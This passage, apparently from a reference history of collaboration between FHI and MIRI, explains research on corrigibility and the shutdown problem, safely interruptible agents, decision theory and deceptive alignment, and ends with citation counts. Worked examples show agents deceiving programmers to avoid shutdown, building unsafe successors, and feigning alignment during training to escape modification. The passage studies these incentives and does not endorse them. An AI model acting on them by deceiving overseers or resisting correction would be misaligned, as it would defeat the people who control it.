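MIRI had already influenced this line of work. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* is one of only three references in the 2010 report, and Armstrong's 2015 acknowledgements include all three of his MIRI co-authors. In "Corrigibility", the requirement that an agent's successors also be corrigible looks most like MIRI's work. MIRI was studying "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals, and Armstrong links to a draft of that work to show how hard it is to keep an agent's values stable. But he had raised a similar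 worry in 2010, warning that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference. The byline does not show who contributed which part.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study correction in miniature, with an agent that has a shutdown button. They look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
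- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
- It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They did not expect anyone to fit real systems with such a button. They wanted a case simple enough for proofs.

The paper's model has three steps. The agent takes an action, a₁. It then observes whether someone has pressed the button, and perhaps other things. It then takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The programmers have written a utility function N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a function S that rewards safe shutdown. The task is to combine N and S so that the agent chooses both actions well.

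The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if someone does. This works only if shutdown is worth the right amount. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a press. The agent can leave the programmers alone, or it can give up one unit of normal utility to either deceive them, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent.

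| Value of shutdown | Leave them alone | Deceive them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutdown is worth 0, the agent does best by deceiving the programmers. If it is worth 20, the agent does best by alarming them, perhaps by doing deliberate harm until they press the button. At 10, the agent leaves them alone. But if it wins a lottery that raises the value of normal operation to 20, a shutdown value of 10 is again too low to prevent deception, which is worth 18.1, compared with 15 for leaving the programmers alone.

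Soares and colleagues therefore adapt Armstrong's method so that the balance adjusts itself. After a press, the agent receives S plus a correction term:

f(a₁) = E[N | no press, a₁] − E[S | press, a₁]

where E stands for expected value. The correction gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, and takes away what it expects to get from S.

Suppose safe shutdown scores 4 on S and anything else scores 0. If the agent leaves the programmers alone, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6. It expects 4 + 6 = 10 if someone presses the button and 10 if nobody does. If it deceives them, the correction falls to 9 − 4 = 5, and it expects 9 in both cases. The chance of a press no longer affects the agent's expected score, so deception only lowers that score from 10 to 9. After the lottery win, deception lowers it from 20 to 19.

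The correction depends only on a₁ and is fixed by the time the agent chooses a₂, so it does not weaken the motive to shut down. Shutting down then gives 4 + 6, compared with 0 + 6 for carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent obeys the button and will not give up any normal utility merely to make a press more or less likely.

### What indifference leaves unsolved

Their proofs also show that the agent chooses a₁ as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, which creates a strange incentive. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N without a press is 10, and the correction term gives the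 agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The philosopher David Lewis used the phrase to criticise evidential decision theory, which favours actions that would be good news to learn about. The arm is harmless, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down. If it expected people to shut it down after news it considered very good, it would have an incentive to change those people.

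Armstrong had faced a similar objection when he presented his original idea on LessWrong in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. One reader proposed playing a lottery and arranging to die after losing, since an indifferent player would then count on the value of winning. Armstrong answered that his formula compares only worlds with the same history up to the chance event. A player who loses and dies gets the utility of having lost and survived. The arm fails under his formula for the same reason. If tails triggers a press, the agent is compensated with the utility it would get if the coin still showed tails but the signal failed, which is zero.

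The 2015 model has no chance event between the button and the shutdown, so it loses this protection. Armstrong kept the event in *Indifference utility functions*, a later note that followed a workshop with MIRI at FHI. The correction in that note compares cases in which someone has pressed the button and the change of goal either fails or goes through. But such an agent still acts as if it had false beliefs, and Soares and colleagues object that it will take bad gambles. It would accept a bet that loses 100 if the signal gets through and gains 1 if the signal fails, even though it knows the signal almost always gets through.

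Readers of the 2015 paper soon proposed a different repair, and MIRI's researchers had found something similar. It bases the compensation on what the agent actually observed. If the button is pressed after tails, the agent gets only what it would have got from tails without the press, so the arm gains nothing. But one version of this repair lets other people exploit the agent. Suppose someone offers the agent 2 units if the button's signal reads "unpressed", for a fee of 1 unit. An agent that knows the button will be pressed should refuse. The repaired agent accepts, because it calculates its compensation as if the signal read "unpressed" and so expects to gain 1 unit.

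Soares and colleagues considered the failure in successor systems harder to fix. They imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy construction machinery. For example, making the machines obey the shutdown button might lower normal utility from 10.1 to 10, while leaving this feature out might mean that a press leads to an accident that S scores at −1,000. With the safe design, the agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. With the unsafe one, it expects 10.1 without a press. After a press, a correction term of 10.1 + 1,000 cancels the accident and again leaves 10.1. The agent chooses the unsafe machines, and would do so however small the gain and however bad the accident, because the correction term compensates it for whatever happens after a press.

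The two workshop papers disagree about whether Armstrong's own version shares this fault. Soares and colleagues write that it does not, but Armstrong lists it as a problem for indifference, because the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create subagents without it. He thinks a small change may solve this. Armstrong's account fits his own theorem better, because an agent that cares only about its present goal until the moment of change has no reason to spend resources on machinery that serves the next one.

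It is also unclear how much an agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. An agent willing to sacrifice anything for this might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Safe shutdown is also hard to define. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the structure could take days. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

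### The later literature on shutdown

In MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI proposed a two-year project costing $200,000. They took the term and the shutdown problem from the 2015 paper, and planned to extend its model to agents that are part of the environment they act on. They could then study cases such as an automated scientist that shuts down on command but leaves its subagents running the laboratories. But they expected a different solution from the 2015 paper's, and hoped to get corrigible behaviour from the agent's uncertainty. People press an off button when something is going wrong, so an agent that wants to serve them but isn't sure how should treat the press as evidence of a mistake.

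The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published in 2017, models this idea. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to the human. Acting is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value will allow the action if it is worth 4 and switch the robot off if it is worth −6, for an average of 2. The robot therefore has a positive reason to leave the switch working, which the indifferent agent of 2015 lacks. This reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that the action is worth 4.

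Ryan Carey expanded on this weakness in "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what that reward is. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the robot's incentive to obey. If the programmers in the example above had left out the possibility that the action is worth −6, the robot would expect to learn nothing from the human's decision. This is similar to the drug example in "Corrigibility". Like the 2015 paper, Carey wants shutdown to work despite programmers' mistakes, and he rejects a safeguard that works only if the whole model of human values is sound. He prefers one that relies on something easier to check, such as a small verified module.

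Carey later worked on shutdown instructability, a formal concept related to corrigibility. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that it leads to appropriate shutdown, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Their definition also requires the human to order a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, whereas the five requirements in the 2015 paper apply only to the agent.

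The philosopher Elliott Thornley worked on the problem at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which was separate from FHI. His paper "The Shutdown Problem" (2024) proves that agents whose preferences meet some ordinary-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thornley keeps the aim of the 2015 paper but rejects the assumption that an agent must be able to compare every pair of outcomes. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time before shutdown. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent, because a small bonus is enough to sway an indifferent agent but need not sway one that lacks a preference. His proposal is one way to follow the 2015 paper's suggestion to move beyond utility maximisation.

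Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) adopts the five requirements as the definition of corrigibility. Nayebi credits utility indifference and the method of "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) with removing some incentives around shutdown, but not with securing honesty or obedient successors. Nayebi also rejects combining everything into one reward, arguing that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across environments where the agent can shut itself down, tamper with its reward, or reach disasters that its reward function mistakenly favours.

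Nayebi replaces the single reward with five utilities in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. With task rewards between −1 and 1, the weights might be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent that acted without waiting for approval would then lose 14 points on deference and could gain at most 2 from the task. The ranking determines how much of the task to sacrifice for safety. Nayebi's scheme also penalises changes in access to the switch without rewarding greater access, so the agent gains nothing by checking the switch endlessly.

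Nayebi describes the paper as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, though Koen Holtman had claimed in 2019 to meet the same five requirements and a sixth, under stated conditions that included a non-hostile environment. Nayebi also does less about successors than Soares and colleagues wanted. The difficulty in 2015 was to give an agent a reason to build corrigible successors, but Nayebi's single-round proof leaves successors out, and the multi-round version simply specifies that every new agent inherits the five utilities. Nayebi also proves that if attackers overwrite an agent's values, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave, although a check over a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi acknowledges that the framework is not ready to use with current language models.

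Max Harms of MIRI has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, dropping the requirement to pursue a separate normal goal. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially no empirical work had tested the idea.

### One paper as evidence

In "Corrigibility", three MIRI researchers built on a technique that Armstrong had invented at Oxford, and they published its faults with him as co-author. Armstrong also discussed those faults in a paper of his own. "Corrigibility" cites eight works, of which three are by FHI staff and one is by a MIRI author. Six of the eight also appear among the 18 references in Armstrong's companion paper, which gives a bibliographic coupling of 6/√(8 × 18), or 0.5. That is high, but the two papers share an author, a subject and a workshop.

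FHI's contribution, however, came almost entirely from Armstrong. He wrote the 2010 report and the companion paper, and he was the only person from FHI who co-wrote "Corrigibility", so all three of its co-authorship links between the institutes involve him. He had already written with Sotala and Shulman, and the paper gave him three new collaborators from MIRI but none from FHI. He thanks Bostrom, Sandberg and other FHI staff in his acknowledgements, which shows that they helped him but not that they worked on shutdown themselves.

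A single paper also cannot show how often the institutes worked together. "Corrigibility" is among the best-known AI papers from either institute, and a typical paper may have had authors from only one of them. Later citations of it are also hard to interpret, because the term "corrigibility" spread further than the paper's five requirements, and an author may cite the paper only for the term. In 2017, for example, Paul Christiano used the term mainly for an AI that actively helps people to stay in control.

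On shutdown, Soares and colleagues disagreed more sharply with Russell's approach, developed nearby in Berkeley, than with Armstrong in Oxford, so these disagreements do not closely follow location either.

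## Joint technical papers since 2016 and the problem of affiliation

### One author, two institutes

After "Corrigibility", Armstrong kept working on shutdown, this time with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, an AI company in London. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how people could repeatedly interrupt an agent that learns by trial and error, without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

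Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Its owners want it to go outside, but it rains half the time, and when it rains someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The owners chose sensible rewards, but their interventions changed the task. Going out for a box is now worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

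"Corrigibility" had tried to cancel such effects by compensating the agent. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, during which it follows a policy its designers chose, such as stopping all movement. A learning method is safely interruptible if the agent still learns to act as well as it could without any further interruptions.

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, and after each step they move the estimate towards a target:

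Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q in the new situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent takes next)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best next action even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, so interruptions lower its estimates.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent can choose between two places. In the first, nobody interrupts it and it earns 0.9 on every step. In the second, it earns 1 on every step, except that it loses a step's reward when someone interrupts it. Without interruptions, the first place is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and the second is worth 2. If people interrupt at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning still learns to choose the second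 place. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. During an interruption, the modified algorithm computes its target from an action it would have chosen itself.

The proofs for both methods assume that the agent can always return to any situation, so it never makes an irreversible mistake. The chance that the agent obeys an interruption must start below one and approach one gradually, because constant interruptions would stop it from exploring. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result, in all deterministic computable environments, for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. They also assume that the designers got the reward function right, whereas "Corrigibility" was about agents whose goals might be wrong.

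*Safely Interruptible Agents* lists Armstrong under both FHI and MIRI on its first page. FHI announced the paper as a collaboration between Oxford and DeepMind and called him its Alexander Tamas Fellow. MIRI called him a research associate in its post *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) and gave both affiliations in a newsletter later that month. The paper meets the byline rule only if one person can represent both institutes. It links FHI and MIRI in a network of institutions, but links only Armstrong and Orseau in a network of authors. The acknowledgements thank "many people" at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind but name only Alexander Tamas.

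### Predicting a player who predicts you

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) addresses an old problem in game theory. Two players meet repeatedly, and each assigns probabilities to a list of strategies the other might be following. If the other's real strategy is on the list, the player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" and its predictions become accurate. But the other player is also choosing the best response to its own predictions, so the list has to include the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on it.

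Short lists can meet this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. One list that works contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player betrays me, and then betray forever". The best response to any beliefs about which of these strategies the other player is using also has this form. But if the list also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer on it. This is typical, because a predictor usually has to be more powerful than what it predicts, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

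Leike and colleagues solved the problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query about whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some number p. A program can query the oracle about itself, which seems to allow a contradiction, because the program could find out which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other one. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it gives this program each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

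They used such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. No computer can calculate these strategies exactly, but a program can approximate them ever more closely, although it can't compute how close its approximation is.

They also considered players who don't know the rules of the game. A player who always maximises expected reward may avoid an action that could do permanent harm, and so never learn whether it does. Thompson sampling solves this by picking a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acting on it for a while. Players who do this explore enough to approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

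"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" (2016) lists Jan Leike at the Australian National University and Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein at MIRI, so it is a MIRI paper if papers are classified by their printed affiliations. If authors' later posts also count, it is a joint paper, because Leike later spent six months as a fellow at FHI. Counting later posts would also make the 2015 work on reflective oracles joint, because its co-author Paul Christiano was a research associate at FHI when the podcast AXRP interviewed him in 2021. Neither later post is evidence that anyone at Oxford worked on reflective oracles.

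### An appointment with Death

Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares's "Cheating Death in Damascus" is about decision theory, which MIRI studied because a very capable AI might face other agents able to predict its choices. The title refers to an older thought experiment in which a traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow in the city named in his appointment book. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but the book is based on a nearly perfect prediction of her choice.

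Suppose survival is worth 1,000, the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1, and the prediction is right 99 times in 100. Causal decision theory favours the act that would cause the best result, so here it favours the opposite of whatever she plans. If she expects to stay in Damascus, Death is probably waiting there, so leaving looks worth 989 and staying 10. Once she decides to leave, Death is probably waiting in Aleppo, so staying looks worth 990 and leaving 9.

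Levinstein and Soares propose functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. An accurate predictor has to model the same procedure, so a different output would also mean a different prediction. Staying is then worth 10 and leaving 9, so the traveller stays in Damascus and saves the fare. They also use the theory to answer counterexamples to evidential decision theory, which has been accused of "managing the news". They acknowledge that functional decision theory has a weak point, which is that it needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical procedure had a different output from its actual one.

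MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper. According to Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, the journal published it in 2020, at least three years after it first circulated. Soares led MIRI, and Levinstein was a philosopher at the University of Illinois who had earlier worked at FHI. The paper therefore belongs to MIRI under the byline rule and to both institutes under the career rule. With such a long delay, an author's affiliation at publication may differ from where they did the work.

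### Risks from learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about what happens when training produces an AI system with its own objective. It introduced the terms "mesa-optimiser" and "inner alignment" to the field. Its first page lists no affiliation for any of its five authors.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Machine learning always involves at least one optimiser, the training process, which adjusts a network until it performs well. They call this the base optimiser. If the trained network also works by searching, for example by comparing the likely results of several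 plans, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

Programmers choose the objective of the training process, but they don't directly choose the objective of a mesa-optimiser. Training keeps whatever objective leads to good scores. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced humans, who sometimes decide not to have children. They offer the comparison only as an illustration.

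The problem of alignment therefore has two parts. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-optimiser's objective match the training objective. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same score in training. In a new maze with blue doors, the second agent will skilfully navigate to any red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not in new situations.

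They expect that training will often produce pseudo-aligned systems first. Training improves a network in small steps, and an agent that pursues a simple proxy needs fewer working parts than one that also understands how the proxy relates to the real objective. Programmers could add mazes in which the proxy and the real objective lead to different behavior, but they would need to do this for every rival objective that is easier for training to find. The argument is informal and assumes that training finds objectives with shorter descriptions more easily. Under that assumption, the number of rivals grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended objective, and an objective that takes 20 bits to describe could have about a million shorter rivals.

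The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimiser might come to understand the training objective without adopting it, and pursue it only to prevent training from changing its own objective. In the paper's example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in either of those, training makes A its objective, and it reaches B only once in all. Its best plan is to behave perfectly until training ends, going to A twice, and then go to B in the remaining three rounds.

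Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The mesa-optimiser's objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
- It can work out that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

All three conditions are necessary in the grid example. An agent that cared only about the current round, or didn't know its behaviour in training had consequences, would go straight to B, and training would correct it. An agent that expected training to continue forever would gain nothing by waiting.

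Real systems might not meet these conditions. The first seems the least certain, though training might encourage a long-term objective if an agent's actions had lasting effects from one episode to the next. The second is easier to imagine, because each piece of information about the training objective can improve performance, so training could gradually give an agent this information. An agent might also work out its situation from its data, as a stock forecasting system might if its data covered current AI technology. The third depends on what the system expects, so even a mistaken belief that training will end could lead to deception.

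The argument also depends on the assumption that a trained network can contain a search process with a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider this reasonable, but they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for such an objective. A reader could accept their account of mesa-optimisers and still doubt that ordinary training will produce one.

The paper grew out of MIRI's 2018 Summer Fellows programme. Hubinger recalled in the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment* that he and other participants had started working on a problem then known as "optimization daemons". A note on the first page credits MIRI with supporting the research. The paper therefore counts as MIRI's under the support rule, but as neither institute's under the byline rule.

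The authors' careers connect the paper to both institutes. Scott Garrabrant was a researcher at MIRI. Hubinger was a MIRI research fellow when AXRP (2021) interviewed him, but he started that job in November 2019, five months after the paper, according to a copy of his CV on Longterm Wiki. Joar Skalse was a member of FHI during his Oxford doctorate, which he completed in 2025, according to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*. An online profile of his lists both the paper and his FHI membership but doesn't date the membership. A doctorate that ended in 2025 probably began after 2019, so he probably joined FHI after writing the paper. Hubinger has since moved to Anthropic, according to MATS's *Deceptive Alignment*, so assigning papers by their authors' careers would make this an Anthropic paper too.

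In the acknowledgements, Hubinger and colleagues thank Armstrong, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord, all from FHI, for comments on earlier versions. Feedback does not count under any of the three rules, but here it is better evidence of contact between the institutes than a job that one author took later.

### Counting the joint works

The table, compiled for this reference, lists the works discussed so far that could count as joint and shows which institute gets credit under each rule. It leaves out Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited but did not co-write.

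| Work | Byline rule | Support rule | Career rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala, 2012 | Both | Both | Both |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2012 | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013 | Both | Both | Both |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 | FHI | FHI | Both |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014 | Both | Both | Both |
| Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014 | Both | Both | Both |
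| Soares and colleagues, "Corrigibility", 2015 | Both | Both | Both |
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | Both, through one author | Both, through one author | Both |
| Leike and colleagues, 2016 | MIRI | MIRI | Both |
| Grace and co-authors, survey, 2018 | FHI | FHI | Both, if AI Impacts counts as MIRI |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Neither | MIRI | Both |
| Levinstein and Soares, 2020 | MIRI | MIRI | Both |
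| **Joint works** | **6** | **6** | **12** |

The 2014 paper on famous predictions counts as joint on the assumption that Armstrong and Sotala kept the affiliations they listed in 2012. Levinstein and Soares's paper would count as joint under the support rule if it acknowledged funding from FHI.

The byline and support rules give the same total because a joint work needs a tie to each institute. MIRI's funding makes the paper on learned optimisation a MIRI paper under the support rule, but does not connect it to FHI. Riedel and Deibel apply a somewhat looser support rule, and in a few cases they credited an organisation that told them it had very probably supported the author. MIRI made a similar statement about Shulman's work on the AI race paper, and counting that paper would bring the total to seven. Riedel and Deibel also list AI Impacts separately from MIRI, and on that basis the survey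 would not be a joint work even under the career rule.

The strictest count would require two different people, one from each institute, and would exclude Armstrong's paper with Orseau. The total for the same works therefore ranges from five to twelve, depending on the counting rule. Even twelve is too low under the career rule, because the table omits the papers Armstrong wrote alone.

Armstrong co-wrote four of the six works that count under the byline rule, Yudkowsky co-wrote three, and every work has at least one of them as an author. If both men are removed but their co-authors stay, only the 2014 paper on famous predictions still connects the institutes. It links Sotala to Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI at the time. Removing only Armstrong would leave three connecting works, and removing only Yudkowsky would leave four.

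The career rule makes the connection look less dependent on a few people. Eight of the twelve works have Armstrong, Bostrom or Yudkowsky as an author. The other four, which have none of them, are the grain of truth paper, the survey, the learned optimisation paper and "Cheating Death in Damascus". These four count as joint only under the career rule, so the wider range of authors comes mostly from people changing jobs.

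The last work in this tally with separate authors from the two institutes is "Corrigibility", from 2015, nine years before FHI closed. The tally is not based on a full search of both publication lists, so it may omit less prominent joint papers. It can show that the best-known joint work depends on a few people and comes mostly from before 2016, but not what share of either institute's papers were joint.

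### After FHI closed

FHI closed in April 2024, so it can produce no new research, although a journal might still print the affiliation on a delayed paper. A new paper by researchers at MIRI and another Oxford department would not be a joint paper with FHI. MIRI had also stopped publishing its research by default some years earlier. Riedel and Deibel found that, apart from blog posts, the only MIRI papers dated 2020 in their database had first appeared as preprints several years before.

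Under the career rule, new papers can still count as joint. Leike and Taylor, with two other co-authors, returned to the grain of truth problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). It presents a class of strategies that has the grain of truth property for any computable game. Some of those strategies approach an equilibrium even when the players don't know the rules. The paper counts as joint even though Leike had by then left FHI, Taylor had left MIRI, and FHI had been closed for more than a year.

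## What Oxford books take from MIRI, and what MIRI takes from Oxford

Few people wrote papers for both institutes, but many more could use the other institute's work, and reference lists record some of that use. The fullest record on the Oxford side is the bibliography of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which lists about 470 works. Bostrom wrote the book while he was director of FHI.

### Counting the sources of *Superintelligence*

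MIRI published eight of those works: five by Yudkowsky, two by Shulman and one by Peter de Blanc. Yudkowsky also wrote four that appeared elsewhere, including his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and co-wrote the chapter on the ethics of AI with Bostrom, which brings the total to 13. The total rises to 21, or about 4.5 per cent of the bibliography, if it includes every work with at least one author who was on MIRI's staff or one of its research associates when the work appeared. The additional works are three by Shulman, two by Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, and one each by Anna Salamon, Sotala and Daniel Dewey, some with co-authors. A few borderline entries, such as a forecasting website that MIRI built, could raise the total slightly.

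The percentage is low partly because the book covers so much besides AI. Bostrom cites papers on silkworms, embryo selection and the electricity use of data centres. A count by author gives a better sense of MIRI's place:

| Author | Works in the bibliography, alone or with others |
|---|---|
| Bostrom | 35 |
| Sandberg | 12 |
| Hanson | 11 |
| Yudkowsky | 10 |
| Shulman | 6 |
| Armstrong | 5 |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | 5 |
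| I. J. Good, statistician | 4 |
| Stephen Omohundro | 3 |

Works that these authors wrote together count in more than one row. Yudkowsky is one of the most cited authors in the book, but Bostrom cites himself more than three times as often as he cites Yudkowsky. These figures need careful interpretation, because the economic historian Angus Maddison has five entries, as many as Armstrong, mostly for works on economic growth.

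The bibliography also omits some influences on the book, and Bostrom writes that the influences are "too many to fully document". Chapter 14 has a model of an AI race that closely follows the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published as an FHI report in 2013. The bibliography doesn't list the report, but a note thanks Shulman and Armstrong for help with the model. Bostrom also thanks Yudkowsky, Salamon and Fallenstein for long discussions, and Muehlhauser, Shulman and Dewey for especially detailed comments. Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, both on MIRI's staff, helped prepare the manuscript.

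### Goals and motives

The book's argument that superintelligence is dangerous starts from two claims about motives. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be far better than people at science and planning and still want only to make paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi both need energy and materials, and neither can do its work if someone switches it off.

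Bostrom lists five such intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Most of the list comes from Omohundro, who described similar "basic AI drives" in 2008. Brundage's 2015 review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, also compares it with Omohundro's paper. Omohundro did not work for MIRI, but he presented an earlier version of the paper at the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference MIRI organised. Bostrom also cites a 2010 MIRI report by Shulman on whether these drives would lead to catastrophe.

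Bostrom's 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will", already contained both theses, and chapter 7 follows it closely. Bostrom changes Omohundro's idea by treating the drives as reasons that can have exceptions. An agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, but it may do better by changing them if others can see its motives and would cooperate with a different sort of agent. He suggests that people sometimes really adopt new values for this kind of reason, because pretending to hold them takes too much mental work.

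Yudkowsky had made a point close to orthogonality in 2008, when he warned against expecting human motives in a machine that evolution had not shaped. Armstrong defended the thesis at length in 2013. The idea is therefore hard to credit to one institute, although Bostrom named it and wrote the standard statement of it. The thesis is also weaker than some readers think. It is the claim that a brilliant machine could have a worthless goal, and it doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build one.

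### The speed of an intelligence explosion

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which could set off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom took this basic idea from Good. MIRI's contribution concerns how quickly the explosion might happen.

Bostrom expresses the question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

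Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. People supply most of the effort at first. Later the system may supply most of it, and each improvement then increases the effort going into the next.

The result depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose intelligence starts at 1, the system does all the design work on itself, and its effort equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 10 and time is measured in years, intelligence grows at a tenth of its current level per year and doubles about every seven years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, and intelligence gains only one unit per decade. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the growth rate is I²/10, and the equation gives infinite intelligence after ten years. No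 real machine could do that, but the three cases show why small differences in this assumption matter.

Yudkowsky had used the image of a nuclear pile for the same threshold, and in a 2013 MIRI report he examined how much an AI would gain from using its intelligence to improve itself. Bostrom also adopts Yudkowsky's argument that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. A village idiot and Einstein seem far apart to us, but they are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI that took decades to reach the village idiot's level might therefore pass Einstein's soon afterwards.

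Hanson is the main source on the other side. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden takeoff in blog posts and again in a live debate in 2011, but Bostrom's bibliography lists only one post from the exchange, by Yudkowsky. Hanson's economic history appears much more prominently, in the opening pages. He estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Each change made growth roughly 150 to 250 times faster, and another of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom says he puts little weight on this pattern, and he bases his argument on the machines themselves.

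### From complex values to value learning

The second half of the book covers how to control a superintelligence and what goals to give it. MIRI's influence is strongest here, starting with the complexity of value. In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky argued that human values have many separate parts and that leaving out even one could ruin the result. For example, an AI that understood everything people enjoy except variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

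Bostrom accepts this and uses it to explain what he calls the value-loading problem. A programmer can't simply tell a machine to make people happy, because the definition of happiness must eventually be written in terms the machine's code already contains. People underestimate how hard this is for the same reason they underestimate how hard vision is. Seeing feels effortless, and nobody remembers learning to do it as a baby. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's paper and a review by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, both from MIRI.

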